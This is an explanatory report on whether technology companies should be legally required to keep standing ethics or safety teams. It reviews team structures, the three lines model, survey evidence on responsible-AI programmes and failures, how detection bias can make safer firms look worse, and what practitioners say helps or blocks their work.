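# Requiring ethics and safety teams inside technology companies: what the evidence shows

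## What is a standing ethics or safety team, and how could it reduce risk?

A standing ethics or safety team is a permanent group of employees whose main job is to find and reduce the harm that their company's products could do. It differs from a task force that dissolves once a product ships and from a duty that managers add to someone's existing job. Technology companies began to organise this work for artificial intelligence (AI) around 2018. At first it depended on individual advocates, such as an engineer who tested a model for bias out of personal conviction or after a public embarrassment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found a shift from about 2023 towards specialised jobs and routine procedures. Several companies have nonetheless cut, split or merged their teams, which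 raises the question of whether the law should require companies to keep one.

### Who does the work

Job titles vary between companies, and people use the labels loosely. Responsible-AI teams look for bias, privacy loss and unsafe output in AI products. Staff at Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for example, advise on sensitive uses of AI, such as systems that prioritise access to healthcare, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Frontier safety teams work at developers of the most capable general-purpose models and test those models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test for catastrophic risks. Trust-and-safety teams mainly write and enforce a platform's rules on content and conduct, such as those against harassment, fraud and other abuse. Twitter's Trust and Safety department did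 this for years.

Other units oversee the company more broadly. A compliance function monitors whether the company meets its legal duties. Meta has one for the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to appoint compliance officers. Internal auditors check whether other units' controls work, and they report to the board of directors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an internal audit unit, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023). A review board brings together people from several departments to examine projects, usually alongside their other jobs. Intel's responsible-AI council reviews AI projects throughout their life cycle, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*. Committees of the board of directors are the highest level of oversight. Microsoft's Environmental,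 Social, and Public Policy Committee, for example, hears regularly from the company's responsible-AI leaders.

Review boards and board committees seldom have their own staff to test products, so they depend on what others bring to them. If a law required only "an AI ethics body," a company might set up just a committee that meets quarterly.

### From hazard to remedy

A team lowers risk when its work changes a product. For that to happen, the team must notice a hazard, assess how likely and how serious it is, propose a remedy, get the people who control the product to adopt it, and check afterwards that it worked. *Statements of Position* (2026), from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, gives a similar list: identify, assess, manage, monitor and report. "Manage" covers both proposing a remedy and getting it adopted. The two are worth separating because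 a team that can only advise may propose excellent remedies that are never adopted.

Noticing a hazard requires access and someone whose job is to look for it. According to Schuett, gaps arise when nobody is responsible for a diffuse risk, or when two teams each assume the other is handling it. A team that learns about a product only from its builders sees only what they choose to show. Independence also matters, because employees who fear for their jobs may keep concerns to themselves. In October 2026, three dismissed OpenAI safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. CBS News (2026) reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust".

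Assessment takes skilled staff, time, data and often computing power. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI staff frequently have to work within timelines and budgets that product teams set, so their evaluations are surface-level. Staff may also lack the necessary skills. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to remove a model's bias by deleting or ignoring that column of the data. This does not work, because other columns, such as a gap in employment, can carry much of the same information, and without the deleted column nobody can measure whether the model still treats women worse than men.

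To get the problems it finds fixed, a team needs people who can talk to engineers. Staff trained in law, ethics or design often struggled to translate principles into instructions engineers could use, while technical staff struggled to explain audit results to managers. A team of only lawyers or only engineers may therefore fail to get problems fixed, even if it is well funded.

Whether a company adopts an ethics or safety team's work depends on the team's authority. Many of the studies in the review describe leaders who push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Practitioners can resist too. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes how researchers joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found a more pressing problem: practitioners were disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. This evidence comes from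 a handful of interviews at a single organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team without clear decision rights, meaning the formal power to approve, delay or block, will have responsibility "but none of the authority needed to be successful".

To check whether the remedy works, a team needs continued access after launch and some independence from the people who built it, who have an interest in finding that it works. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which offers guidance for developers, therefore recommends separate management for development and testing. When time is short, checking tends to become mere paperwork, and practitioners in several of the studies feared that their own procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises.

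A team's effect on risk depends heavily on its weakest step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team succeeds 90% of the time at each of noticing, assessing, proposing and checking, but the company adopts only 20% of its proposals. About 13% of hazards would then end in a working remedy (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9). Perfect detection would raise that share to about 15%, while doubling the adoption rate would raise it to about 26%. Extra staff mainly help with detection and assessment, so a rule about headcount could achieve little at a company where the team's main obstacle is a lack of authority. Similarly, a veto is of little use to a team that has no time to test anything.

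In real companies, the steps in this arithmetic affect one another. For example, a product manager who needs a team's approval has a reason to show that team the product early. A team can also prevent harm before there is any hazard to report, either by training developers or because developers who expect a review design for it. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some autonomy). Such benefits are hard to measure because they produce no findings or overruled launches to count.

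### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide this work using the three lines model. The first line is the managers who build and run a product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, law or security, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal auditors, who give the board an independent view of how well everyone else manages risk. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that auditors may also offer advice, as long as they take on no management responsibility or decision-making authority.

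The model's origins are unclear, but Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, places them in the late 1990s or early 2000s. Regulators adopted it after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies had formally adopted the model, although some of their practices resembled it. The IIA published its current version in July 2026 and kept the basic structure.

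MAI-Image-2, a Microsoft model that generates images from written descriptions, can show how the roles would be divided. (Microsoft's own account of the work uses a different framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) The first line is the model's developers and the managers of Bing Image Creator, the product that uses it. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. They are responsible for safeguards against such images and for the result if those safeguards fail.

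The second line would be the central specialists: the people who review generative AI before release, and the AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They would look for risks the developers have overlooked, such as convincing fake photographs of real people, and judge whether the test results justify confidence in the filters. Microsoft's internal auditors, as the third line, would examine the process. They would check whether the reviewers saw the final version of the model, what grounds any manager who overruled them had, and whether reports of abuse after launch reached somebody who could act on them. The auditors would report their findings to the board's audit committee, where the managers responsible for the launch could not edit them.

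An ethics or safety team does not fit neatly into this scheme because its work can include both first-line tasks, such as designing a filter, and second-line tasks, such as challenging a launch. When the same people do both, they end up judging their own product. Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. For the largest companies, he would rather expand the existing risk team's role than create a new team for AI, which could make it unclear who is responsible for what. His reasoning is an argument against the simplest mandate, which would require every company to set up a new AI unit.

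Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model helps companies reduce risk, keep their boards informed or comply with regulations. He did find studies of internal audit alone, including one in which researchers surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited business units. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. A perceived decline is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents, and the sample was small. Stronger studies are difficult because researchers cannot assign organisational structures to companies at random, and no two companies apply the model in the same way.

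Critics have also pointed to failures in practice. First-line managers have often had incentives to put profit before caution. Second-line staff may work so closely with the business that they adopt its tolerance for risk, or may lack the expertise to challenge it. Each of the three layers can also end up relying on the other two. Schuett takes these objections seriously but thinks they concern how companies apply the model more than the model itself. He still considers it plausible that the model would reduce risks from AI, but acknowledges that his argument is theoretical.

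### Central, embedded and mixed teams

Companies also have to decide where to place their specialists. The specialists can work in a separate, central unit that serves the whole company, or they can be embedded in research or product groups and report to those groups' managers.

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 12 experts whether companies should centralise responsible AI management. Half agreed or strongly agreed. Yet 11 of the 12 mentioned central management in their written comments, and most of the panel favoured a mixture in which a central team sets standards and answers for the results, while business units apply the standards. Twelve opinions cannot show which structure prevents more harm. Some of the panellists also lead responsible AI work at their own companies, so their support for a central team is not surprising.

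The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages. A central team can apply one standard across all products, concentrate scarce expertise and give the company a single point of accountability. Because its head does not run a product, the team is under somewhat less pressure to launch. The main drawback is that it is further from the work. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, who strongly disagreed with centralising, argued that putting every project through the same controls becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex, and that responsible development should involve everyone in the chain. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large technology company that had both product teams and central teams. The remark in its title illustrates another danger, that colleagues come to treat the subject as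 somebody else's business.

Embedded specialists hear about design changes early and can help write the fix, so they should be better at noticing hazards and getting remedies adopted. But they report to managers who want to ship, and each sees only part of the company's risk. This trade-off is part of the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that the research leaders for each risk area all report to its head of safety.

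Microsoft combines central oversight with support inside its product groups. A council of corporate vice presidents meets senior leadership every quarter, the Office of Responsible AI runs the central review of sensitive uses, and "champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the company's rules. Microsoft reports that between July 2025 and June 2026 this system handled more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten of the latter every working day. That is too many for a central team to study in depth, so employees answer a short set of factual questions and an automated process routes each product to the requirements that match its risk. These totals measure workload, so judging the system's effect would also require knowing how many products changed because of a review and whether the changes worked.

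A company with a mixed arrangement also has to decide how much the central team covers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the team becomes a bottleneck if it covers every use of AI in the company, but if it covers only recognised AI projects, the company may miss risks elsewhere.

The remaining questions are whether these teams make products safer in practice and whether a law can create teams that do. A legislature can require a company to staff a team far more easily than it can make managers act on the team's findings.

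## Do companies with responsible-AI programmes report fewer failures?

Most of the numbers come from surveys of executives, and the results conflict. In one survey, companies that built up their responsible-AI programme before expanding their use of AI reported nearly 30% fewer failures. In another, companies with the largest responsible-AI teams reported 16% higher financial losses than companies with smaller teams. Both results could occur even if programmes and teams had no effect on safety.

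Most of the figures come from five surveys. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022) presents the results of the earliest, run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Responsible AI Management* (Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz) reports on a smaller survey from Ohio State University. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, by researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture. The other two, both from 2025, are *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* by the accounting and consulting firm EY, and *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* by the IT services company Infosys.

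| Survey | Sponsor or organiser | Who answered | What they answered about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renieris and colleagues | BCG (sponsor), MIT Sloan Management Review | 1,093 executives in 96 countries, at organisations with revenue above $100 million; spring 2022 | AI failures; how widely the programme applied and what it covered |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Cisco (funder), Ohio State University | 75 people at US companies; February to July 2023 | Which of 14 activities the company carried out; how much value they brought |
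| Reuel and colleagues | Stanford University and Accenture | 1,000 senior executives, at companies with revenue of about $500 million or more; February and March 2024 | Roles and structures in place; safeguards in full use |
| EY | EY | 975 top executives; 2025 | Ten responsible-AI measures; losses from AI |
| Infosys | Infosys | 1,500 executives in seven countries, at companies with revenue above $1 billion; March and April 2025 | AI incidents, losses and their severity; the responsible-AI programme |

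BCG, EY, Infosys and Accenture all sell services that help companies manage the risks of AI, so they stand to gain if executives conclude that responsible-AI programmes are worthwhile. Their figures may still be accurate, but they choose which comparisons to publish.

### Programme maturity and failures

In the 2022 survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said their organisation had experienced an AI failure. The term covered everything from "mere lapses in technical performance" to outcomes that put people at risk, so both a poor sales forecast and an unfair refusal of a loan could count. The researchers used an algorithm to sort organisations into three maturity groups, based on how widely the programme applied across the organisation and how much it covered, such as principles, policies, fairness and safety. The most mature group, called Leaders, made up 16% of the sample, or about 175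 organisations.

The figure of nearly 30% comes from *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, where Mills, Singer and colleagues describe it as the advantage of companies that put scaling their responsible-AI programme ahead of scaling their AI. But Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, told the trade publication CIO Dive that companies with mature AI and a leading programme had 30% fewer system failures than companies with mature AI alone. Only the first description would support advice to build the programme early, because it is about the order in which companies did things. The second is about what they had in place when they answered.

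The second comparison has the merit of comparing heavy users of AI with each other, since a company with hundreds of AI applications has more chances to fail than a company with three. The researchers classed a company's AI as mature if the respondent reported either a large number of applications in some business areas or AI "at scale" in most of them. But restricting the comparison to these companies leaves fewer than 175 Leaders, so a few dozen answers could account for much of the difference.

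Even the basic failure rate is uncertain. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, from the same collaboration with BCG, 70% of respondents acknowledged at least one AI system failure. In EY's and Infosys' surveys, 99% and 95% of companies had losses or incidents. The gap suggests that the reported rate depends heavily on what each survey counts as a failure.

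In the same article, 17 of 20 experts agreed that mature programmes minimise failures. Several added that the answer depends on what "mature" and "failure" mean. Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica pointed out that even an organisation with a mature programme may not act on a failure it detects, especially when the failure "is beneficial for the business model".

BCG repeated the survey in 2023 and 2025. In its 2026 article on the latest round, which had 1,221 respondents, BCG reported that the share of organisations with some kind of programme had risen from 52% in 2022 to 85%, while the share with a fully mature one had risen only from 16% to 25%. Many had written policies and trained staff but had done little to test their systems. The article does not compare failure rates between mature and immature programmes, so it is not evidence for or against the 30% figure. The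 share of mature programmes also did not rise steadily, since BCG (2023) had put the share of Leaders at 29%. BCG noted in 2023 that different people had answered each year, so these surveys cannot show whether any particular company improved.

### Losses, controls and team size

Because almost every company in EY's survey had lost money through AI, EY could compare only the size of losses and the number of problems. Companies that had defined responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than companies that had not, but a company can publish principles without hiring anybody. Companies with losses above $10 million had on average 4.5 out of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less. This suggests that controls may matter, but it does not show who ran them.

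The closest thing to an ethics or safety team in EY's results is an oversight committee. Companies with such a committee and real-time monitoring were more likely to report gains in revenue, cost savings and employee satisfaction. EY adds that companies with these measures see "far fewer risks", but gives no figure for the difference.

Infosys reported that companies with more than 25 full-time responsible-AI staff lost 16% more on average than companies with smaller teams, and their incidents tended to be more severe. The success rate of AI projects also fell from 24% to 21% as teams grew.

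Losses were 16% higher at companies with large teams than at those with smaller teams, but companies with large teams also ran more AI projects. They ran 24% more than companies with mid-sized teams of five to 25 people, and 1.5 times as many as companies with teams of five or fewer. If the 16% difference also holds against mid-sized teams alone, large teams had about 6% lower losses per project (1.16 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.94), and the gap would be wider in a comparison with the smallest teams. This calculation is rough, because Infosys gives the 16% figure only for all smaller teams together. It also ignores company size, and Infosys found that larger companies have larger teams.

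The success rate is also a poor measure of safety. Infosys defined it as successful deployments divided by all projects started, so a team that stopped a dangerous project would lower its company's score.

Infosys also graded companies against its own standards for responsible AI. The companies that met the standards in all four areas lost 39% less per incident than those with lower grades, and their incidents were 18% less severe. But only 25 of the 1,500 companies qualified, so a few unusual cases could change these averages substantially.

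### Programmes without teams

A programme can consist of policies, training and software that many people handle alongside their other work. A finding about programmes is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a law requiring a standing team.

Reuel and colleagues gave executives a list of "dedicated RAI [responsible AI] roles and structures" and asked them to select all that their company had. About 52% of respondents said their company had a cross-discipline team that builds and tests ways to make AI responsible, 45.5% said it had an AI ethics board or equivalent, and 25% said it had a dedicated role among its top executives. The wording does not distinguish permanent teams from groups of people who meet alongside their other duties.

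The survey then gave each company an organisational score, covering matters such as governance, risk processes, training and support from leaders. A separate operational score covered safeguards in full use, such as measures against bias or attacks. On the organisational score, 9% of companies reached the top level, compared with 0.8% on the operational score, and none reached it on both. By the companies' own account, structures were far more common than working safeguards. The survey did not measure failures, so it cannot show whether companies with more safeguards did less harm.

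Companies that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of managing many risks, but the scoring method may also contribute. Respondents answered only about safeguards for the risks they had named, and the score was the average across those safeguards, so a company that named more risks needed more safeguards to earn the same score.

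The Ohio State survey covered 14 programme activities. The most common was tracking changes in law and policy, which 94% of companies did. About 60% had given responsibility to a specific person, and a similar share had given it to a specific unit. Only 25% measured how well their programme performed, so most would have had little evidence of their own about whether it reduced failures.

Respondents named product quality as the programme's largest benefit. They attributed it slightly more to accuracy and meeting customers' expectations than to fewer defects. These answers were impressions, and they were generous. Everyone who rated the programme's overall value reported at least some, including people who had said their company's programme did not exist or had not yet been implemented. The sample was also tiny, with 75 usable replies to a survey whose main invitation went to 35,000 people.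 Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that companies with developed programmes may have been more willing to answer.

### Why the safer company can look worse

All these surveys count only the failures that somebody noticed, and a good team notices more of them. Suppose firm A has 10 failures in a year and a team that detects 80% of them, while firm B has 20 failures, no team, and detects 30%. Firm A would detect 8 failures and firm B would detect 6, although firm B had twice as many.

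| | Firm A, with a team | Firm B, without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Failures recorded | 8 | 6 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 14 |

Firm A would report a third more failures than firm B, although it had half as many. The bottom row shows A's real advantage, but nobody at either company knows those numbers. If A's team detected only 60% of failures, the two firms would record six each. Above 60%, A would look worse than B. In general, a team that halves a company's failures will appear to increase them if it more than doubles the share the company detects.

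In BCG's 2023 survey, 51% of organisations that used seven different methods to evaluate AI tools from outside suppliers uncovered lapses, compared with 24% of those that used three. BCG reasonably treats the higher figure as a sign of better checking. But it also cites, in favour of regulation, the finding that companies subject to certain rules detected fewer failures than others (32% against 38%). Fewer detected failures could mean safer systems or less thorough checks, and the survey does not show which.

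### Other explanations for the results

Good teams can look worse because they detect more failures, but other biases make them look better. A company with careful managers is likely to set up a responsible-AI team and also to test its software properly, keep good records and train its staff, so it would have fewer failures even if the team did nothing.

Failures can also lead companies to set up programmes. Infosys found that companies with higher maturity scores had generally experienced five or more types of AI incident, compared with three or fewer at companies with lower scores, and suggests that many companies build up their programmes because of incidents. A survey taken soon after a company's failures would link its new team to failures that happened before the team existed.

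Finally, executives grade their own companies. Mills, Duranton and colleagues asked executives at 1,034 large organisations to rate their programme overall and then answer 21 detailed questions, in *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*. Based on the detailed answers, about 55% of the organisations were less advanced than the executives believed. The true share could be higher, because the same executives gave the detailed answers. In EY's survey, only 12% of top executives and 11% of chief risk officers could match the right controls to five AI risks.

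An optimistic executive may overrate the programme and also forget or play down failures. Across a thousand companies, that alone would produce a correlation between highly rated programmes and few reported failures. Nobody has measured the size of these biases, so researchers cannot subtract them from the 30% figure.

### Public records of incidents

Public records of AI incidents avoid the problem of self-assessment. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest to using them to answer this question. It examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for signs that companies had met various duties to monitor and report problems. Companies had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI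 Act, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The researchers treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that a company detected itself was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. The sample also starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, so for older incidents "compliance" can only mean behaviour resembling the later rules. The researchers warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better governed in other ways. They did not record whether a company had a responsible-AI team.

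Public databases also miss failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the two most prominent ones draw mainly on news and trade media. A famous company will probably attract more coverage than an obscure supplier with the same faults, and a failure that a team fixes before anyone outside notices does not appear in the databases.

Academic research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have linked the size or independence of governance staff to recorded incidents. *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026), for instance, related what selected US public companies disclosed about AI to what they disclosed about governance risks, not to recorded incidents. More disclosure may reflect better governance, more trouble or just longer reports.

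### A better study

A stronger study would measure the team separately from the programme. Each year, researchers would record the team's staff, budget and access to products, whom its head reports to, and whether it can delay a launch. They would use company records instead of asking executives for a rating.

Outsiders would measure the outcomes. They could run the same tests on every company's products and count serious incidents per product or per user, so that a company did not look worse just because it had more AI. To count incidents, they would need a common definition and a duty to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to gaps between how incidents are defined, monitored and reported, and proposes a reporting template as a starting point. The United States had no central database in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats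 Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described a campaign by the Future Society, a non-profit, to create one. Researchers who study banks already have better outcome data.

Outside testers could also help to estimate how many failures each company misses. In the invented example, suppose testers find five of firm A's failures, four of which the firm had already recorded. Its detection rate is then about 80%, so its eight recorded failures give an estimated total of 10 (8 ÷ 0.8). If testers find 10 failures at firm B, three of which it had recorded, its detection rate is about 30% and its six recorded failures give an estimated total of 20 (6 ÷ 0.3). These estimates correctly rank firm A as safer, although it recorded more failures.

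This method assumes that the testers and the company find failures independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the estimate of the total will be too low. As a check, researchers could plant known faults in a test version of a product and count how many the company finds.

To establish cause, researchers would also need companies that gained a team for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. A law that required a team only above a certain revenue could provide them. Researchers could then compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it, before and after the law took effect. They would have to watch for companies that restructured to stay below the threshold, and they would struggle to isolate the team's effect if the law imposed other duties at the same revenue.

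A single company could also run a smaller experiment by extending its team's review to lower-risk products in random order and having outsiders compare the products reviewed early with those still waiting. This would show whether review reduces failures at that company, but not how much the team's independence matters, since every product would come under the same management. For now, the evidence on independence comes mainly from interviews with people who do the work.

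## What do the people who do this work say helps or blocks it?

People who work on ethics and safety inside companies mostly say the obstacle is that executives approve of the work but do not prioritize it when it would cost money or delay a launch. They say they achieve more when they see a product early, when a senior executive backs them, when managers earn credit for reducing risk, and when they can cite a law.

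The broadest evidence comes from a review by Deng and colleagues of 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Only two included a controlled experiment, and only nine had participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older machine learning systems that classify or predict, so they provide little evidence about generative AI or frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. These ties are more of a concern for the review's positive findings than for its negative ones, since a technology company's employees have little reason to exaggerate how badly the industry supports this work.

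### What has changed since 2019

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when this work was still new. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. One participant took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues to win support.

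Testing for bias was also haphazard. In many of the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers had never tested for bias at all. Studies published after 2023 describe companies with established procedures for testing, and some teams now look for bias in the training data before they build the model. Some employees' performance targets include keeping good records of how a model was evaluated. Companies have also set up steering committees and review boards.

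Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies, so some of the apparent progress may be due to who took part. The researcher Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. That is good evidence that attitudes changed, but companies' budgets may not have changed with them.

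### Staff, time and money

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than building and releasing products. A paper could be counted even if only a few participants said this, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. But the complaint is as common in recent papers as in early ones, so the new jobs and procedures have not removed it.

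Many of the studies describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed. Managers tend to keep software engineers and data scientists on the main product, which leaves few people able to run technical tests. Teams also lack designers, policy specialists and staff who work with users. Team members take on tasks outside their jobs, which researchers often cite as a cause of burnout. Some colleagues choose other work because it comes with more resources. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), one practitioner said that "you get tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ends with performance targets and deadlines.

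Start-ups find ethics and safety work harder than large companies that have dedicated teams. Their staff often recognise that they should check a model for bias, but the company is struggling to survive and needs to release something quickly. Companies without a team are therefore often the least able to pay for one.

### Early or late involvement

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have little formal authority and must win colleagues over one by one. Product teams were mostly friendly, but they often asked for advice only when they were about to release a trained model. By then, there was no time to collect new data or retrain the model, which a serious fix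 could require. Participants who joined a project at the design stage said they could still change the product's direction. One, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would remove most of product teams' anger towards reviewers.

Consultation comes late partly because executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers have to meet those dates. Frequent reorganisations also make the work harder. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. Staff who depend on personal relationships to get anything done may have to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

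Product managers may also assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the work. Earlier researchers had found that engineers and ethics staff see product managers as the decision-makers, but the product managers said they uphold standards set by their superiors. Some, usually at larger companies, believed that specialist teams had already made sure the product was responsible. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

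This finding suggests that requiring a dedicated team could make everyone else less careful, especially if the team reviews only what others bring to it.

Early access also does not guarantee that engineers will listen. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, drew on more than 70 ethics workshops they had run with engineering teams at Google since 2019. Engineers lost interest when the discussion seemed remote from their own product, and they dismissed facilitators who did not understand the technology. The researchers argue that making review compulsory is not enough to get engineers to think seriously about harm. They were assessing their own programme, without formal measures of its results, and the teams had volunteered. Teams required to attend would probably be harder to engage.

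### Executive backing and the power to decide

A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support her team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Another participant pointed out that her team must have had some executive support to exist, but it lacked staff time, compulsory reviews early in development, and the authority to require changes before launch. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor with only one ignored recommendation would count towards that figure, so it does not show how often companies reject advice.

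Smith and colleagues used their survey to test whether leadership matters. Respondents reported which conditions existed at their workplace, such as committed leaders or a policy on generative AI, and which of eight responsible practices they had adopted. After adjusting for company size and industry, the researchers found that leadership commitment went with higher adoption of all eight. The odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42. (The odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups.)

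The largest odds ratio, 14.44, was for the link between adversarial testing, the work that red teams do, and having a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues say a policy makes such testing up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference. Suppose 3% of respondents without a policy did such testing. An odds ratio of 14.44 would then imply about 31% among those with a policy, or roughly ten times the share. That is still a large difference, but this survey could have the same biases as the surveys of executives, because a careful company may do both things anyway and respondents were reporting on their own employers.

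Review boards' formal authority varies between industries. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, eight of whom had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Both boards in finance and three of the four in health could approve or block an algorithm. The one government board and the one technology company board could only advise, and the technology company's board reviewed only documentation.

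On three of the eight boards, membership was part of somebody's job, and all three boards could block an algorithm. The other five were made up of volunteers, and only two of them could. One participant said that volunteers struggled to contribute on time because their main jobs came first. Eight boards are too few to show a general link between paid duties and authority, but one is plausible, since a company that lets a board stop a product has a reason to make sure its members take part.

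A board with the authority to approve algorithms can delay them. A participant in finance said the board approved low-risk algorithms almost instantly and took two weeks to a month over complex ones. In health care, approval could take more than a year if the algorithm would run in a setting with electronic health records. Seven of the 17 participants said people saw responsible-AI governance as losing the organisation money because it slowed development. Ten said governance worked best when it used structures the organisation already had, such as its risk or privacy procedures. This supports Schuett's preference for expanding an existing risk team over creating a new one, at least in companies whose risk team is competent.

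Deng and colleagues found that such boards remain rare across industry and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to product development. Practitioners have wanted more authority for years. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups of participants recommended a power to veto AI systems regardless of commercial considerations. The one technology company's board that Hadley and colleagues describe has no such veto. This is more informative than the workshop participants' support for one, because they chose to attend out of concern for responsible AI.

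### Pay, promotion and personal risk

Companies usually reward product managers for launches, growth and revenue. One manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager can miss a promotion if a review stops a launch. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they took steps to protect data privacy, but only 25% said they audited generative AI tools and 14% said they did adversarial testing. Clear incentives were associated with audits, bias tests and adversarial testing, but had no statistically significant link with privacy protection or with measures to make a system more transparent. Smith and colleagues suggest that individuals can do the tasks that need fewer resources on their own initiative, while a company has to organise and reward those that need more.

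Responsible-AI staff struggle to earn rewards because success in their work often means that nothing goes wrong. No participant in the study by Hadley and colleagues could give a clear threshold for calling a review board successful. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, and one in finance treated the absence of public failures as success. One participant said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they scored poorly on measures of code or efficiency.

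Teams can be asked for proof that they cannot produce. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down to reduce harm. He never saw strong enough evidence, partly because the company's data systems did not support the research.

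Some staff get around this by presenting ethics as a matter of product quality. One participant said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This can work when a fault annoys customers, as when a voice assistant fails to understand some accents, but it is less useful when a product harms people who never buy it. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also said arguments about profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

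People who persist can put their own careers at risk. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Other participants said the pressure was often worse for women and people from ethnic minorities, some of whom felt the greatest duty to speak up. A team that relies on its members' courage will find fewer problems once the most outspoken leave.

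### The law as an argument inside the company

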